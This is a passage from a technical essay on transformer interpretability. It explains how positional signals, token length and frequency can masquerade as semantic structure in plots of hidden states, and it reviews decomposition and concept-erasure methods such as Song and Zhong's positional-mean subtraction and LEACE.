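Other properties of tokens can also be mistaken for meaning. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) trained small language models whose input vectors are made from pictures of the tokens. Bochkov drew each token in a standard font, with the letters side by side, and resized the image to 32 by 32 pixels. The 1,024 pixels were then turned into a vector, reduced with PCA and scaled to length one. These vectors stay fixed during training, so training can't add information about what words mean. They also contain no information about a token's position in the sequence.

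A t-SNE plot of these vectors nevertheless shows prominent clusters, which correspond to the number of characters in each token. Someone who didn't know where the vectors came from could easily read meaning into these clusters, since long tokens are often whole words and short ones are often word fragments or punctuation. Bochkov also plotted the trained input embeddings of Mistral Nemo, an ordinary language model. Related words, such as animals or professions, tended to lie closer together in that plot, but the cloud as a whole looked mostly uniform, with less clear clusters than the plot of vectors without meaning.

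Bochkov attributes the clusters to resizing: squeezing several letters into the same square raises the average pixel density, which PCA then captures as a main source of variance. PCA's role is doubtful, because the models use vectors of 1,024 numbers and PCA therefore keeps as many components as there are pixels. It only centres and rotates the data, and this can't affect t-SNE because every distance stays the same. The differences must already exist in the images, although the final scaling may strengthen them.

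Density may not fully explain the pattern either. Five letters in a row have about the same proportion of black as one letter, and resizing alone shouldn't change this proportion much. It could rise if strokes thicken when the program converts grey pixels back to black and white. Longer tokens also have more and narrower strokes, which could separate them from short ones even at equal density. Redrawing the plot with the same amount of black in every image would show which explanation is right. Plotting only five-character tokens would show what structure remains when length is constant, just as plotting a single position does for hidden states.

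Frequency and syntax are harder to separate from meaning. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) warn that the geometry people see may mostly reflect frequency and syntax. They measured how far each input embedding strayed from its own average during training. In two families of GPT-style models, Pythia and SmolLM2, common tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In the two sizes of EuroBERT, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. This evidence is indirect, because movement during training need not produce a cluster in the finished model. Their concern about syntax rests on earlier findings that grammatical structure can occupy prominent directions in the vectors.

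Token length, frequency and part of speech can also vary with position, for instance when many passages open with "The". To account for this, one can regress each plotted axis on these three properties, then add position and measure how much more of the variation it explains.

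## How can position be separated from content?

The simplest method is to subtract from each hidden state the average hidden state at its position. At position 300, for example, this removes whatever all sequences have in common and leaves the differences between texts. Song and Zhong developed this idea into a method that splits every hidden state into four parts. Their method uses only averages, so it works for any layer of any transformer.

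### The four parts of a hidden state

For sequence $c$ and position $t$ in one layer, the decomposition is

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t},$$

where

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac1C\sum_c h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac1T\sum_t h_{c,t} - \mu,$$

and the residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other three. The overall average $\mu$ is the same for every token. All tokens at position $t$ share the positional mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$, and all tokens of sequence $c$ share the sequence mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$. The difference between "bank" at position 40 and "the" at position 41 of the same article is therefore mostly in the residual.

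Suppose that each hidden state is a single number and that there are two sequences of three tokens:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Sequence B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The overall average is $\mu = 4$. The positional means are −2, 0 and 2, and the sequence means are −1 for A and 1 for B. A's second token should then be $4 + 0 - 1 = 3$. It is actually 2, so its residual is −1. The residuals are 0, −1 and 1 for A, and 0, 1 and −1 for B.

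Statisticians know this arithmetic as two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which they use, for example, to separate the effects of fertiliser and soil on a harvest. Here the two factors are position and sequence. The squared deviations from the overall average split in the same way:

$$\sum_{c,t}\|h_{c,t}-\mu\|^2 = C\sum_t\|\mathrm{pos}_t\|^2 + T\sum_c\|\mathrm{ctx}_c\|^2 + \sum_{c,t}\|\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}\|^2.$$

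In the example this gives $26 = 16 + 6 + 4$, so position accounts for 62 per cent of the variance, sequence for 23 per cent and the residual for 15 per cent. Unlike the relative norm, these are true shares of variance.

As with $R^2$, noise inflates position's share in a small sample. With 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens, independent noise would produce a share of only about 0.016 per cent.

### Computing it and redrawing the plot

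1. Cut the texts into sequences of equal length, without overlaps, and run them through the model.
2. Keep one layer and leave out the first token of each sequence.
3. Compute $\mu$ and the positional means.
4. Subtract $\mathrm{pos}_t$ from every hidden state at position $t$.
5. Fit a new PCA, t-SNE or UMAP to the corrected vectors. The old PCA axes may mostly follow position, so reusing them could hide whatever the subtraction has uncovered.
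6. Colour the new plot once by position and once by sequence, and compare it with the original.

In the small example, the corrected values are 3, 2 and 4 for A and 5, 6 and 4 for B. Before the correction, A's third token and B's second token both had the value 6, although they differ in both text and position. Their values are now 4 and 6. The third tokens of A and B still have the same value, as they should, because the two sequences don't differ at that position.

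The same subtraction would remove the whole ring from the earlier example with cooking and law texts, because every position is equally common in both topics. Only the topic axis would remain, and PCA would show the topics as two separate points.

A fair check of the correction estimates the positional means from half of the sequences, subtracts them from the other half, and measures the share of each axis's variance that position still explains there ($R^2$). In the sequences used to estimate the means, this $R^2$ is exactly zero after the subtraction, whether or not the correction would work on other texts. With small samples, the split also avoids the problem of subtracting from each token an average that includes it.

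Song and Zhong used sequences of 512 tokens for GPT-2, BERT and BLOOM, and described this as the longest context from training. That length is right for BERT, but GPT-2's position table has 1,024 entries, so their positional means cover only the first half of GPT-2's range. Correcting a longer passage requires computing the remaining means first.

### What the sequence means of GPT-2 have in common

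One of Song and Zhong's plots for GPT-2 is a heat map of cosine similarities among the positional means of 128 positions and the sequence means of 128 sequences. The sequences come from four documents, 32 from each, in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The similarities between positional means change smoothly across the map, while those between sequence means form four bright blocks, one for each document. The similarities between positional means and sequence means are close to zero.

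They also measured these similarities in other models and averaged them over the layers. On OpenWebText they found:

| Model | Sequence means, same document | Sequence means, different documents | Positional means against sequence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| BERT | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| BLOOM | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.158 |
| Llama 2 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.190 |

The contrast in GPT-2 is stable across layers, with standard deviations of only 0.04 within documents and 0.01 between them. Separating position from content reveals these groups, which a PCA plot dominated by position would not show.

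The labels in this comparison are documents, so it only weakly supports Song and Zhong's reading of the groups as topics. Two pieces of one document share much more than a topic. They usually have the same author, names and formatting, and a web page may repeat its menu or copyright notice. Clusters of different documents about the same subject would be better evidence that the sequence means reflect meaning.

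Shared vocabulary alone might produce the blocks. A sequence mean averages over many tokens, so two pieces of a document about sailing could have similar means because both contain "boat" and "wind". One could test this by averaging only the word embeddings from the input table, before the model has processed any context. If the four blocks were equally clear there, the later layers would have added nothing to them. In the heat maps for BLOOM and Llama 2, the blocks become clearer with depth, which suggests that the layers do contribute.

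### Are position and content at right angles?

In GPT-2, the positional means and the sequence means have a cosine similarity of 0.051, which corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. Song and Zhong conclude that they are nearly orthogonal, which would make position and content easy to separate.

The decomposition doesn't guarantee this. In the example with single numbers, all positional means and sequence means lie on the same line, yet the sums of squares add up perfectly. What the arithmetic does guarantee is that the inner products average to zero, because the positional means add up to zero and so do the sequence means:

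$$\sum_{t,c}\mathrm{pos}_t\cdot\mathrm{ctx}_c = \Big(\sum_t \mathrm{pos}_t\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_c \mathrm{ctx}_c\Big) = 0.$$

An average of positive and negative similarities would therefore give almost no information about orthogonality. Only their absolute values are informative.

The paper describes its GPT-2 figure of 0.051 as an average in one place and as a maximum in another, and it gives about 0.1 as the value for random vectors. In 768 dimensions, two unrelated vectors have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03, and the largest among 10,000 such pairs would be around 0.14. If 0.051 is an average absolute value, position and content in GPT-2 are slightly less orthogonal than unrelated vectors. If it is a maximum, they are far more orthogonal than expected by chance, so something in training must keep them apart. The overlap is small in either case, so the practical conclusion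 is the same. The values for BLOOM and Llama 2 are above the paper's random baseline, so near-orthogonality isn't a general property of transformers.

Orthogonality could help an attention head. Write two hidden states as $h = p + q$ and $h' = p' + q'$, where $p$ and $p'$ hold position and $q$ and $q'$ hold everything else. If the head's weight matrix consists of a part $L$ that acts only within the positional subspace and a multiple $\alpha$ of the identity, orthogonality leaves

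$$h^\top W h' = p^\top (L + \alpha I)\,p' + \alpha\, q^\top q'.$$

The mixed terms vanish, so the head can score position and content independently. Song and Zhong found that many heads in GPT-2 roughly have this structure, plus noise, except that the second part is a general diagonal matrix. They also proved that the attention weights can be split into separate factors for position and content, with an error that shrinks as the overlap does. The proof shows that orthogonality would be useful, but not that training produces it for this reason.

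### Removing the whole positional subspace

Subtracting positional means requires the position of every token. A method that doesn't is to delete all the directions in which the positional means vary. If the columns of $V$ are the $k$ leading principal directions of the positional means, the corrected vector is

$$h' = h - VV^\top(h - \mu).$$

This removes everything in those $k$ directions, whatever its source. In the single-number example, it would turn all six values into 4, because there is only one direction and position varies along it. Subtraction instead leaves 3, 2, 4 and 5, 6, 4.

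Noise would make the estimated means of 512 positions span 511 dimensions, two thirds of the 768 in GPT-2, and deleting all of them would ruin the plot. Deleting only $k = 11$ dimensions, Song and Zhong's rough estimate for GPT-2, would leave the curve's smaller components in the data, and a sensitive classifier could still use them to predict position.

In GPT-2, deleting the positional directions should change the sequence means only slightly. If a sequence mean had a cosine similarity of 0.051 with each of eleven orthogonal directions, deleting them would remove $11 \times 0.051^2$, or about 3 per cent, of its squared length. We can't make the same estimate for individual tokens, because Song and Zhong didn't compare the positional means with the residuals.

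### Erasing position with LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed a more careful way to delete a property from a set of vectors, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). After erasure, no linear classifier should be able to predict the property better than by making the same guess for every vector. They prove that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean. If the classes are positions, the mean at each position must equal the overall mean.

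Many transformations achieve this. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance, among all those that apply the same linear map and shift to every vector:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

$W$ rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, $P$ selects the directions correlated with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues give a small example that carries over well to position. Let the first coordinate be 1 for one topic and −1 for the other. Let the second be the same topic value plus a position value, which is 1 for late tokens and −1 for early ones. The four possible vectors are

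$$(1,2),\quad (1,0),\quad (-1,0),\quad (-1,-2).$$

Only the second coordinate is related to position, so projecting out the positional direction sets that coordinate to zero. This leaves two points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and discards the topic information in the second coordinate. LEACE uses the first coordinate to help predict the second. It produces (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which contain no information about position and keep all of the variance due to topic. The projection changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

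Subtracting the positional means gives the same result here. In general it alters the vectors even less than LEACE, because it can use each token's position label. Belrose and colleagues derive the smallest possible change for this case too and call it Oracle LEACE. For one label per position, their formula reduces to

$$h'_{c,t} = h_{c,t} - \mathrm{pos}_t,$$

so Song and Zhong's subtraction is the gentlest way to make position undetectable to a linear classifier. Since the position of a token in a plot is always known, there is seldom a reason to choose LEACE for this purpose.

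LEACE can also remove too much when a property has hundreds of values. It removes one dimension for every independent difference between class means, however small. The means for GPT-2's 1,024 positions could differ in all 768 dimensions, in which case LEACE would map every token to the overall average. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) contains a similar case, in which the property to be erased was itself an embedding with as many independent directions as the data. LEACE set every vector to zero, even though some of the correlations were small.

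One remedy is to group positions into 20 bins, which limits the loss to 19 dimensions but leaves positional differences within each bin. Another is to describe position with about ten low-frequency cosines, which closely approximate the inner products between smooth positional means. LEACE accepts such numerical labels, but its guarantee then covers only linear regression.

### How much damage erasure can do

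Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on grammar instead of position. They removed all linear information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE. With SAL, an older method based on an orthogonal projection, it rose to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting words by their frequency alone. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

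Both methods remove the same grammatical information, so the gap of 1.5 bits must come from other information that the orthogonal projection destroys. This is a strong reason to check what else a subspace contains before projecting it out. Positional directions might be safer to remove than grammatical ones, at least in GPT-2, but this would need to be checked for a new model.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), another older method, trains a classifier, deletes the directions it relies on and repeats the process. To erase 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE needed to delete 17 dimensions. The choice of method also changed the conclusions about BERT, since erasing parts of speech affected word prediction most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with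 LEACE. A plot drawn after INLP could also mislead, because a cluster may disappear just from losing so many dimensions.

LEACE can make vectors longer because its projection is oblique. In some early experiments, their lengths grew without limit at certain layers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection.

None of these linear methods removes every trace of position. Suppose early tokens have the values 1 and −1 on some axis, and late tokens have 3 and −3. Both averages are zero, so subtraction and LEACE have nothing to remove, but a t-SNE plot could still show late tokens as two separate outer groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that neural networks may still recover a property after linear erasure, and therefore includes nonlinear classifiers in its tests. It also discusses SPLINCE, a variant that erases one property while preserving the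 covariance with a chosen label. This would help someone who already has topic labels, but not someone looking for unknown clusters.

### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

Luo and colleagues tried a much cruder correction, which they call clipping. They linked a few extreme coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to the positional embeddings, then set those coordinates to zero in every hidden state. They clipped only coordinate 557 in BERT, and coordinates 588 and 77 in RoBERTa. Coordinate 588 had the highest value in every RoBERTa vector they examined, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88 per cent of them.

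Clipping reduced the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens to nearly zero in both models. In RoBERTa, the average had been above 0.5 in every layer after the input. Occurrences of the same word in different sentences became more similar relative to random pairs, so the outliers had made these models seem more sensitive to context than they are.

The effect on tasks that depend on meaning was mixed:

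| Task | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word sense in two sentences (accuracy) | 67.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Sentence similarity, STS-B (rank correlation × 100) | 58.6 | 63.1 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, SST-2 (accuracy) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

The gain on word senses is too small to prove much, especially as each figure is the best over all layers and nine thresholds, chosen on the same 5,428 sentence pairs used to measure it. The improvement in sentence similarity is more convincing because it occurred on all seven datasets, although RoBERTa gained only 0.1 on one of them. Even after clipping, both models did worse on four of the seven than averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding that ignores context. Clipping made little difference in the sentiment task because a classifier trained on the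 vectors could learn to ignore the outliers.

These results don't show that clipping removes positional artefacts from plots. Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values vary little from token to token. Such values belong mostly to the overall average $\mu$ in Song and Zhong's decomposition, not to the positional means. PCA subtracts $\mu$, and $\mu$ doesn't affect the distances that t-SNE uses. Clipping matters for cosine similarity and for UMAP plots based on it, but it would leave a spiral of positions almost unchanged.

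It is also unclear how a positional embedding could produce the same outlier in every token. In BERT, only the embedding of the first position has an extreme value at coordinate 557. Luo and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation spreads this value to other tokens, since the same learned gain multiplies the coordinate in all tokens and is unusually large in the early layers. But a gain can only enlarge a value that is already there. A learned constant added to every token would explain the pattern more directly, and RoBERTa has an unusually large one at coordinate 588. If so, position would contribute less to the outlier than the title of their paper suggests. Luo and colleagues present clipping as an illustration and recommend more systematic corrections, such as whitening, which rescales the data to equal variance in all directions. Whitening would weaken a dominant positional axis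 but not remove it.

### Unequal lengths and headlines

The decomposition can go wrong if the sequences differ in length. Suppose that two texts have no differences in content and both follow the positional values 0, 2 and 4, but one ends after its second token. Their averages are then 2 and 1, so their sequence means differ even though the texts are identical as far as they overlap. In a plot of sequence means, short texts could form a cluster for this reason alone. Cutting all sequences to the same length solves the problem. Otherwise, one can estimate all the means together by choosing the values that minimise

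$$\sum_{(c,t)\ \text{present}} \|h_{c,t} - \mu - \mathrm{pos}_t - \mathrm{ctx}_c\|^2.$$

A more serious problem is that the mean at each position also includes the content typical of that position. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for headline words and 0 for all others, in a collection where 80 per cent of the sequences begin with a headline. The average at the first positions is 0.8. Subtracting it moves headline words to 0.2 and the openings of the other sequences to −0.8. This removes most of the real difference between headlines and ordinary text, and creates an artefact in which the ordinary openings form a separate group.

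Position can be separated from content with random starting points or with positional means from a run on random tokens, as in the tests for position. Means from real text should come from the same kind of text as the plot, because GPT-2's positional pattern differs in strength between web pages and code.

### Effects that don't simply add up

The decomposition assumes that a sequence shifts all its tokens by the same vector. This can't be quite true of a GPT-style model, which has very little information about the topic at the second token. Suppose that the topic coordinate goes from 0 to 1 to 2 over three tokens of a recipe, and from 0 to −1 to −2 over three tokens of a contract. The positional means are all zero, and the sequence means are 1 and −1. Subtracting both leaves residuals of −1, 0 and 1 for the recipe, and 1, 0 and −1 for the contract. A plot of these residuals would put the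 start of the recipe next to the end of the contract. Subtracting only the positional means gives a plot that correctly shows the two topics starting together and moving apart.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, allow for such growth. Zhong is also a co-author of the original decomposition. They write the hidden state at position $t$ as

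$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average at position $t$, $\theta_k$ is a vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token $s_t$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to one and can change as the model reads more of the sequence. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received a list of statements by one of three invented personas. The weight of the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. A single mean for the whole sequence would average over this increase.

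Most of their experiments use small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In one, every sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice. In another, every sequence comes from one of three Markov chains, in which each token's probabilities depend on the previous token. The researchers tested whether the effects of task and current token add up by measuring the interaction, the share of explained variance that two separate effects can't account for. It never exceeded 1.3 per cent for the dice. For the Markov chains, it was below 2 per cent in the first three layers but reached 42 and 51 per cent in the last two.

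Yan and colleagues traced this late interaction to the model's prediction of the next token. They conclude that task and token don't really interact, because adding the model's output scores to the regression accounted for almost all of the interaction. That conclusion seems too strong. In a Markov chain, the right prediction depends on the combination of task and current token, so the scores are themselves an interaction between the two. With dice, the current roll doesn't affect the next one, which explains why the effects of task and token add up so well there. Text is more like the Markov chains than the dice, which is a reason to be cautious about additive decompositions in the last layers of a language model.

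### What is left in the residual

Song and Zhong call the residual "not negligible" and note that it contains information about individual tokens, but they didn't study it closely. They can't separate this information from interactions between position and sequence, because each sequence in their data has only one token at each position. Yan and colleagues could measure interactions because they had many hidden states for every combination of task and token. Something similar is possible with ordinary text if one treats the 32 sequences from a document as repeated measurements. Averaging them at each position would show whether the document's effect changes along the sequence.

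After the positional correction, a plot of individual tokens may still group them by word and hide their topics, because the identity of each word is mostly in the residual. Yan and colleagues met this problem in the Markov-chain models, where the current token caused about as much variance as the task. They ran PCA on the hidden states, grouped the results into three clusters without using task labels, and took the cluster centres as task vectors. In a model trained on a more varied set of tasks, these vectors identified the most probable task at only 51 per cent of positions. When they first removed the effect of the current token, the figure was 99 per cent. This step would be harder with natural text, because most of the tens of thousands of vocabulary entries are too rare to give a reliable average.

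## Does the problem arise in models that add no positional vector, and in image models?

Position also affects hidden states in image models and in language models that add no positional vector. In GPT-style models, the causal mask alone can cause this, because a token near the start of a sequence has fewer tokens to attend to than one near the end. The effect is usually weaker than in GPT-2, and it also takes other forms, some of which remain after subtracting the positional means.

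### Position from the causal mask alone

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed sequences of 512 random vectors, instead of text, to a GPT-style model with untrained, random weights and no positional embeddings. They then trained a small classifier to guess each vector's position from the model's output. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 128 places. The classifier did better, and its error fell as the number of layers rose.

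The explanation lies in how averages behave. In an untrained model the attention scores are all close to zero, so a token attends about equally to itself and to every earlier token. The token at position $m$ therefore receives the average of $m$ unrelated value vectors, and the variance of such an average shrinks as $m$ grows. If $d$ is the length of the hidden states and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random weights, each coordinate of the attention output has the variance

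$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}.$$

With $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, this variance is 0.094 at the first position, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.0002 at the last. The model then adds the attention output to the token's own vector, which has a variance of 0.0004 at every position. The attention output is the larger part of the sum up to about position 236, and the token's own vector is the larger part after that. Layer normalisation gives all the sums the same length but doesn't change these proportions, so the position remains detectable.

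The formula also explains why late positions are hard to tell apart. The variance halves between tokens 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2 per cent between tokens 500 and 501. BERT can't use this signal, because without a causal mask every token averages over the whole sequence.

Chi and colleagues also trained a model without positional embeddings on web text. After training, its lowest layer still followed the formula closely, but its higher layers didn't. They suggest that higher layers rely more on meaning.

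If the vectors vary less at later positions, a plot would show early tokens scattered widely around a dense core of late ones, and a reader might mistake the core for a group of related words. Subtracting the mean at each position wouldn't remove this pattern, because a smaller variance doesn't change the mean. Comparing the spread of the points at different positions would reveal it.

### A curve that averaging hides

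Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point to a second effect of the mask. The tokens at positions 10 and 11 average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their hidden states are similar. If the attention weights are equal and the value vectors are at right angles and equally long, the cosine similarity between the attention outputs at positions $m$ and $n$, with $m < n$, is

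$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} = e^{-(\ln n - \ln m)/2}.$$

This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11. It is 0.5 for both positions 10 and 40 and positions 100 and 400, because it depends only on the ratio of the two positions.

Similarity therefore falls smoothly with distance, as it does for GPT-2's positional means, but distance now depends on the logarithm of position. A PCA plot would show the attention outputs of a passage as a curve, with the early tokens far apart and the late ones close together. When the outputs are scaled to length one, those of tokens 1 and 10 are 1.17 units apart, while those of tokens 256 and 512 are 0.77 apart.

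This curve depends on the value vectors of the text's own tokens, so its direction differs from text to text, unlike that of the curve in GPT-2. Averaging over many texts would cancel it, so neither plotting the positional means nor subtracting them would show that position is responsible. Someone who plotted a single article could see a smooth path from beginning to end, find no such path in the averages, and conclude that it reflects the story. Shuffling the article's tokens would show that this is a mistake, because the curve would keep its general shape.

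To measure the effect, Zuo and colleagues counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens is also the more similar one. Chance gives 0.5. They used small 6-layer models without positional embeddings on four tasks with strings of digits, such as addition and reversing a number:

| Layer | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.47–0.49 | 0.48–0.58 |
| 1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.80–0.95 |
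| 2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96–0.98 |
| 6 (last) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.76–0.85 |

One layer of attention is enough to produce the pattern. The untrained models are more informative, because in trained ones neighbouring tokens might be similar because of the task. However, the sequences had at most about 22 tokens, so the table can't show how well the pattern persists over hundreds of tokens, where the formula predicts very small differences between neighbours.

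In the trained models, similarity between neighbours was a better guide to position than the variance that Chi's team proposed. In one example, the variances in the last layer ran in the reverse order.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments with training data in which the important tokens came at the beginning or at the end. Models with a causal mask and no positional scheme learned a preference only for the beginning, while models with sinusoids or RoPE could learn either preference. This fits the formulas, which separate early positions clearly and late ones hardly at all.

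### What RoPE adds

Most recent open models use RoPE, and *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 among them. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that the attention weights of a RoPE head depend on position even if every token in the input is the same.

But unequal weights don't by themselves put position into the hidden states. If all tokens are the same, they all have the same value vector $v$, and any weighted average of them is also $v$. In a RoPE model, a passage that repeats a single word would therefore have the same hidden state at every position, so it would be a misleading control.

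A start marker changes this. Suppose that the first token is a marker with the value vector $b$ and that the token at position $m$ gives it the weight $a_m$. If all the other tokens are the same, the attention output is

$$v + a_m\,(b - v).$$

As later tokens give the marker less weight, they move away from it along a straight line. If the weights are equal, $a_m = 1/m$. The same holds for ordinary text if we average over many passages and let $v$ stand for the average value vector. This line runs in the same direction every time, unlike the text-specific curve, so it appears in the positional means.

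In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) looked for traces of absolute position in three families of RoPE models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). For each attention head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and predicted the attention scores from the distance between the tokens, fitting a separate value for each distance. They then added the two tokens' absolute positions as predictors and measured how much more of the variance in the scores this explained.

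The gain was small for most heads. The largest gain for a single head was 5 per cent in Llama, 11 per cent in Qwen and 24 per cent in Mistral. In Llama, the average gain was 1.2 per cent on Wikipedia text and between 1.1 and 1.3 per cent on random tokens, so it didn't come from the wording. Most of the gain came from the first five positions. It was about four times smaller over the next seven, and little remained beyond the first 25 tokens.

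Ruscio and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the mask and partly to position information already in the hidden states. To separate the two, they removed the mask without retraining the models and counted the part of the effect that disappeared as the mask's share. For the first five positions, that share was 80 per cent in Qwen, 62 per cent in Llama and 49 per cent in Mistral.

These shares are rough at best. A model that has never attended to later tokens may behave oddly when it is allowed to, and this could change the scores for other reasons. The proposed mechanism also works through the sum in the softmax, but the researchers compute their measure from the scores *before* the softmax. The mask can affect those scores only through the hidden states from earlier layers, so the two causes are hard to separate. The concentration in the first 25 tokens is more reliable, and it agrees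 with the $1/m$ patterns above.

They also found that part of what looks like an effect of the first position comes from the start marker, a token that Llama and Mistral put in front of every text. Later tokens give this marker much of their attention, and when the researchers moved it to position 8, counting from 0, the attention followed. But in Llama, position 0 still received a good deal of attention from at least one head, and in Qwen, which has no start marker, the first token attracted attention whatever it was. Both the marker and the position therefore seem to matter. Leaving the first token out of a plot may not be enough if a start marker also occurs later in the text, for instance where someone has joined several documents.

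The experiments measured attention scores, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a plot of hidden states.

Plots of queries and keys carry a more obvious risk. RoPE's rotation places the keys of one repeated word exactly on a ring in each pair of coordinates. Anyone who plots queries or keys from a RoPE model should check whether the software saved them before or after the rotation, because RoPE itself creates some of the rings seen afterward.

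### How strong is position in BLOOM and Llama 2?

Song and Zhong's relative norm allows a direct comparison with GPT-2. These are their averages over layers:

| Model | Positional scheme | Web pages | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vector | 0.84 | 0.76 | – |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.31 | – |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

(The layer-by-layer values for GPT-2 on Wikipedia average 0.86, so the 0.76 is probably an error.) BLOOM's strongest positional direction has about 9 per cent (0.30 squared) as much variance as the first principal component. For Llama 2 the figure is between 0.5 and 4 per cent, so position is unlikely to determine the first axis of a PCA plot of Llama 2's individual tokens.

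In BLOOM, the ratio on web pages rises above the average to 0.59 in the last layer listed, which corresponds to 35 per cent. The Llama 2 averages cover only layers 0 to 12, although the model has 32 layers after the input.

Neither BLOOM nor Llama 2 adds position at the input layer, so that layer is a useful check. With 6,400 sequences, chance differences between the positional means should produce a ratio of roughly $1/\sqrt{6400} = 0.0125$, and BLOOM's ratio is 0.012 to 0.013. One layer later it is about ten times as high. Over the same layer, Llama 2's ratio rises from about 0.03–0.04 to between 0.06 and 0.22, depending on the text. As in the small models without positional embeddings, a single layer is enough to add positional information to the embeddings.

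A plot can show positional patterns even when the ratio is low. Song and Zhong left out the first token, but any other tokens with oversized vectors would increase the variance along the first principal component and so lower the ratio. If such outliers are removed to make the plot clearer, position could matter more among the remaining tokens. The ratio is also irrelevant to plots of positional means alone, which show almost nothing but position, however weak its effect.

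BLOOM dates from 2022 and Llama 2 from 2023. Repeating the measurement on Qwen3 or Gemma 3 would be easy and would show whether low ratios are typical of RoPE models.

### A curve or a few extreme positions?

The stable rank of the positional means (their total variance divided by the variance of the first component) is 1, its minimum, when the means lie on a straight line, and 2 when they form a ring. BLOOM's is mostly between 1.2 and 1.4 after the input, compared with about 1.9 for GPT-2. On web pages, Llama 2's is 1.00 in the first five layers and rises only to 1.05 by layer 11.

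A stable rank that rounds to 1.00 means that the first component accounts for at least 99.5 per cent of the variance. Llama 2's positional means therefore can't form a ring or a pronounced arch in these layers. They could be spread evenly along a line, or nearly all of them could sit close together with a few far away, because the stable rank doesn't depend on where the points lie along the line.

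The simple model with a start marker suggests the second possibility. If the mean at position $m$ lies at a distance of $1/m$ along a line and the first token is left out, token 2 alone contributes 41 per cent of the variance over 512 positions, and tokens 2 to 11 together contribute 89 per cent. The means then lie on a straight line, but the first few tokens take up almost all of its length. The LLaMA plots that Ning's team published in November 2025 look more like this than like an evenly spaced line, with a tail of early positions and a dense cloud of later ones.

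The model is too simple to be conclusive. It describes one layer and assumes equal attention weights, whereas trained heads weight some tokens much more than others. A few very large vectors could also give a stable rank of 1.00. If a single position caused it and the other 510 varied independently of that direction, its mean would have to be about 320 times as far from the centre of the others as they typically are. It would help to plot the first component against token position and to recompute the stable rank without the first 25 positions. If the positions really are evenly spaced along a line, the stable rank should hardly change.

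A stable rank near 1 is consistent with Song and Zhong's estimate of about nine dimensions for Llama 2, because nine components can stand out from the noise even though the first has nearly all the variance. But the weaker components can be misleading in a plot, since plotting software usually stretches each axis to fill the panel. A second component with 0.3 per cent of the variance can then look as important as the first, and an almost straight line can look like a wide curve.

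### Grid patterns in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A token's position is its place in the grid of patches, and most of these models add a positional embedding for it. Researchers often compute three principal components of the patches' hidden states and use them as the red, green and blue values for colouring each patch. The resulting map has the shape of the image, so it shows every token's position, unlike a scatter plot of text tokens. However, a reader can still mistake a positional pattern for something in the picture.

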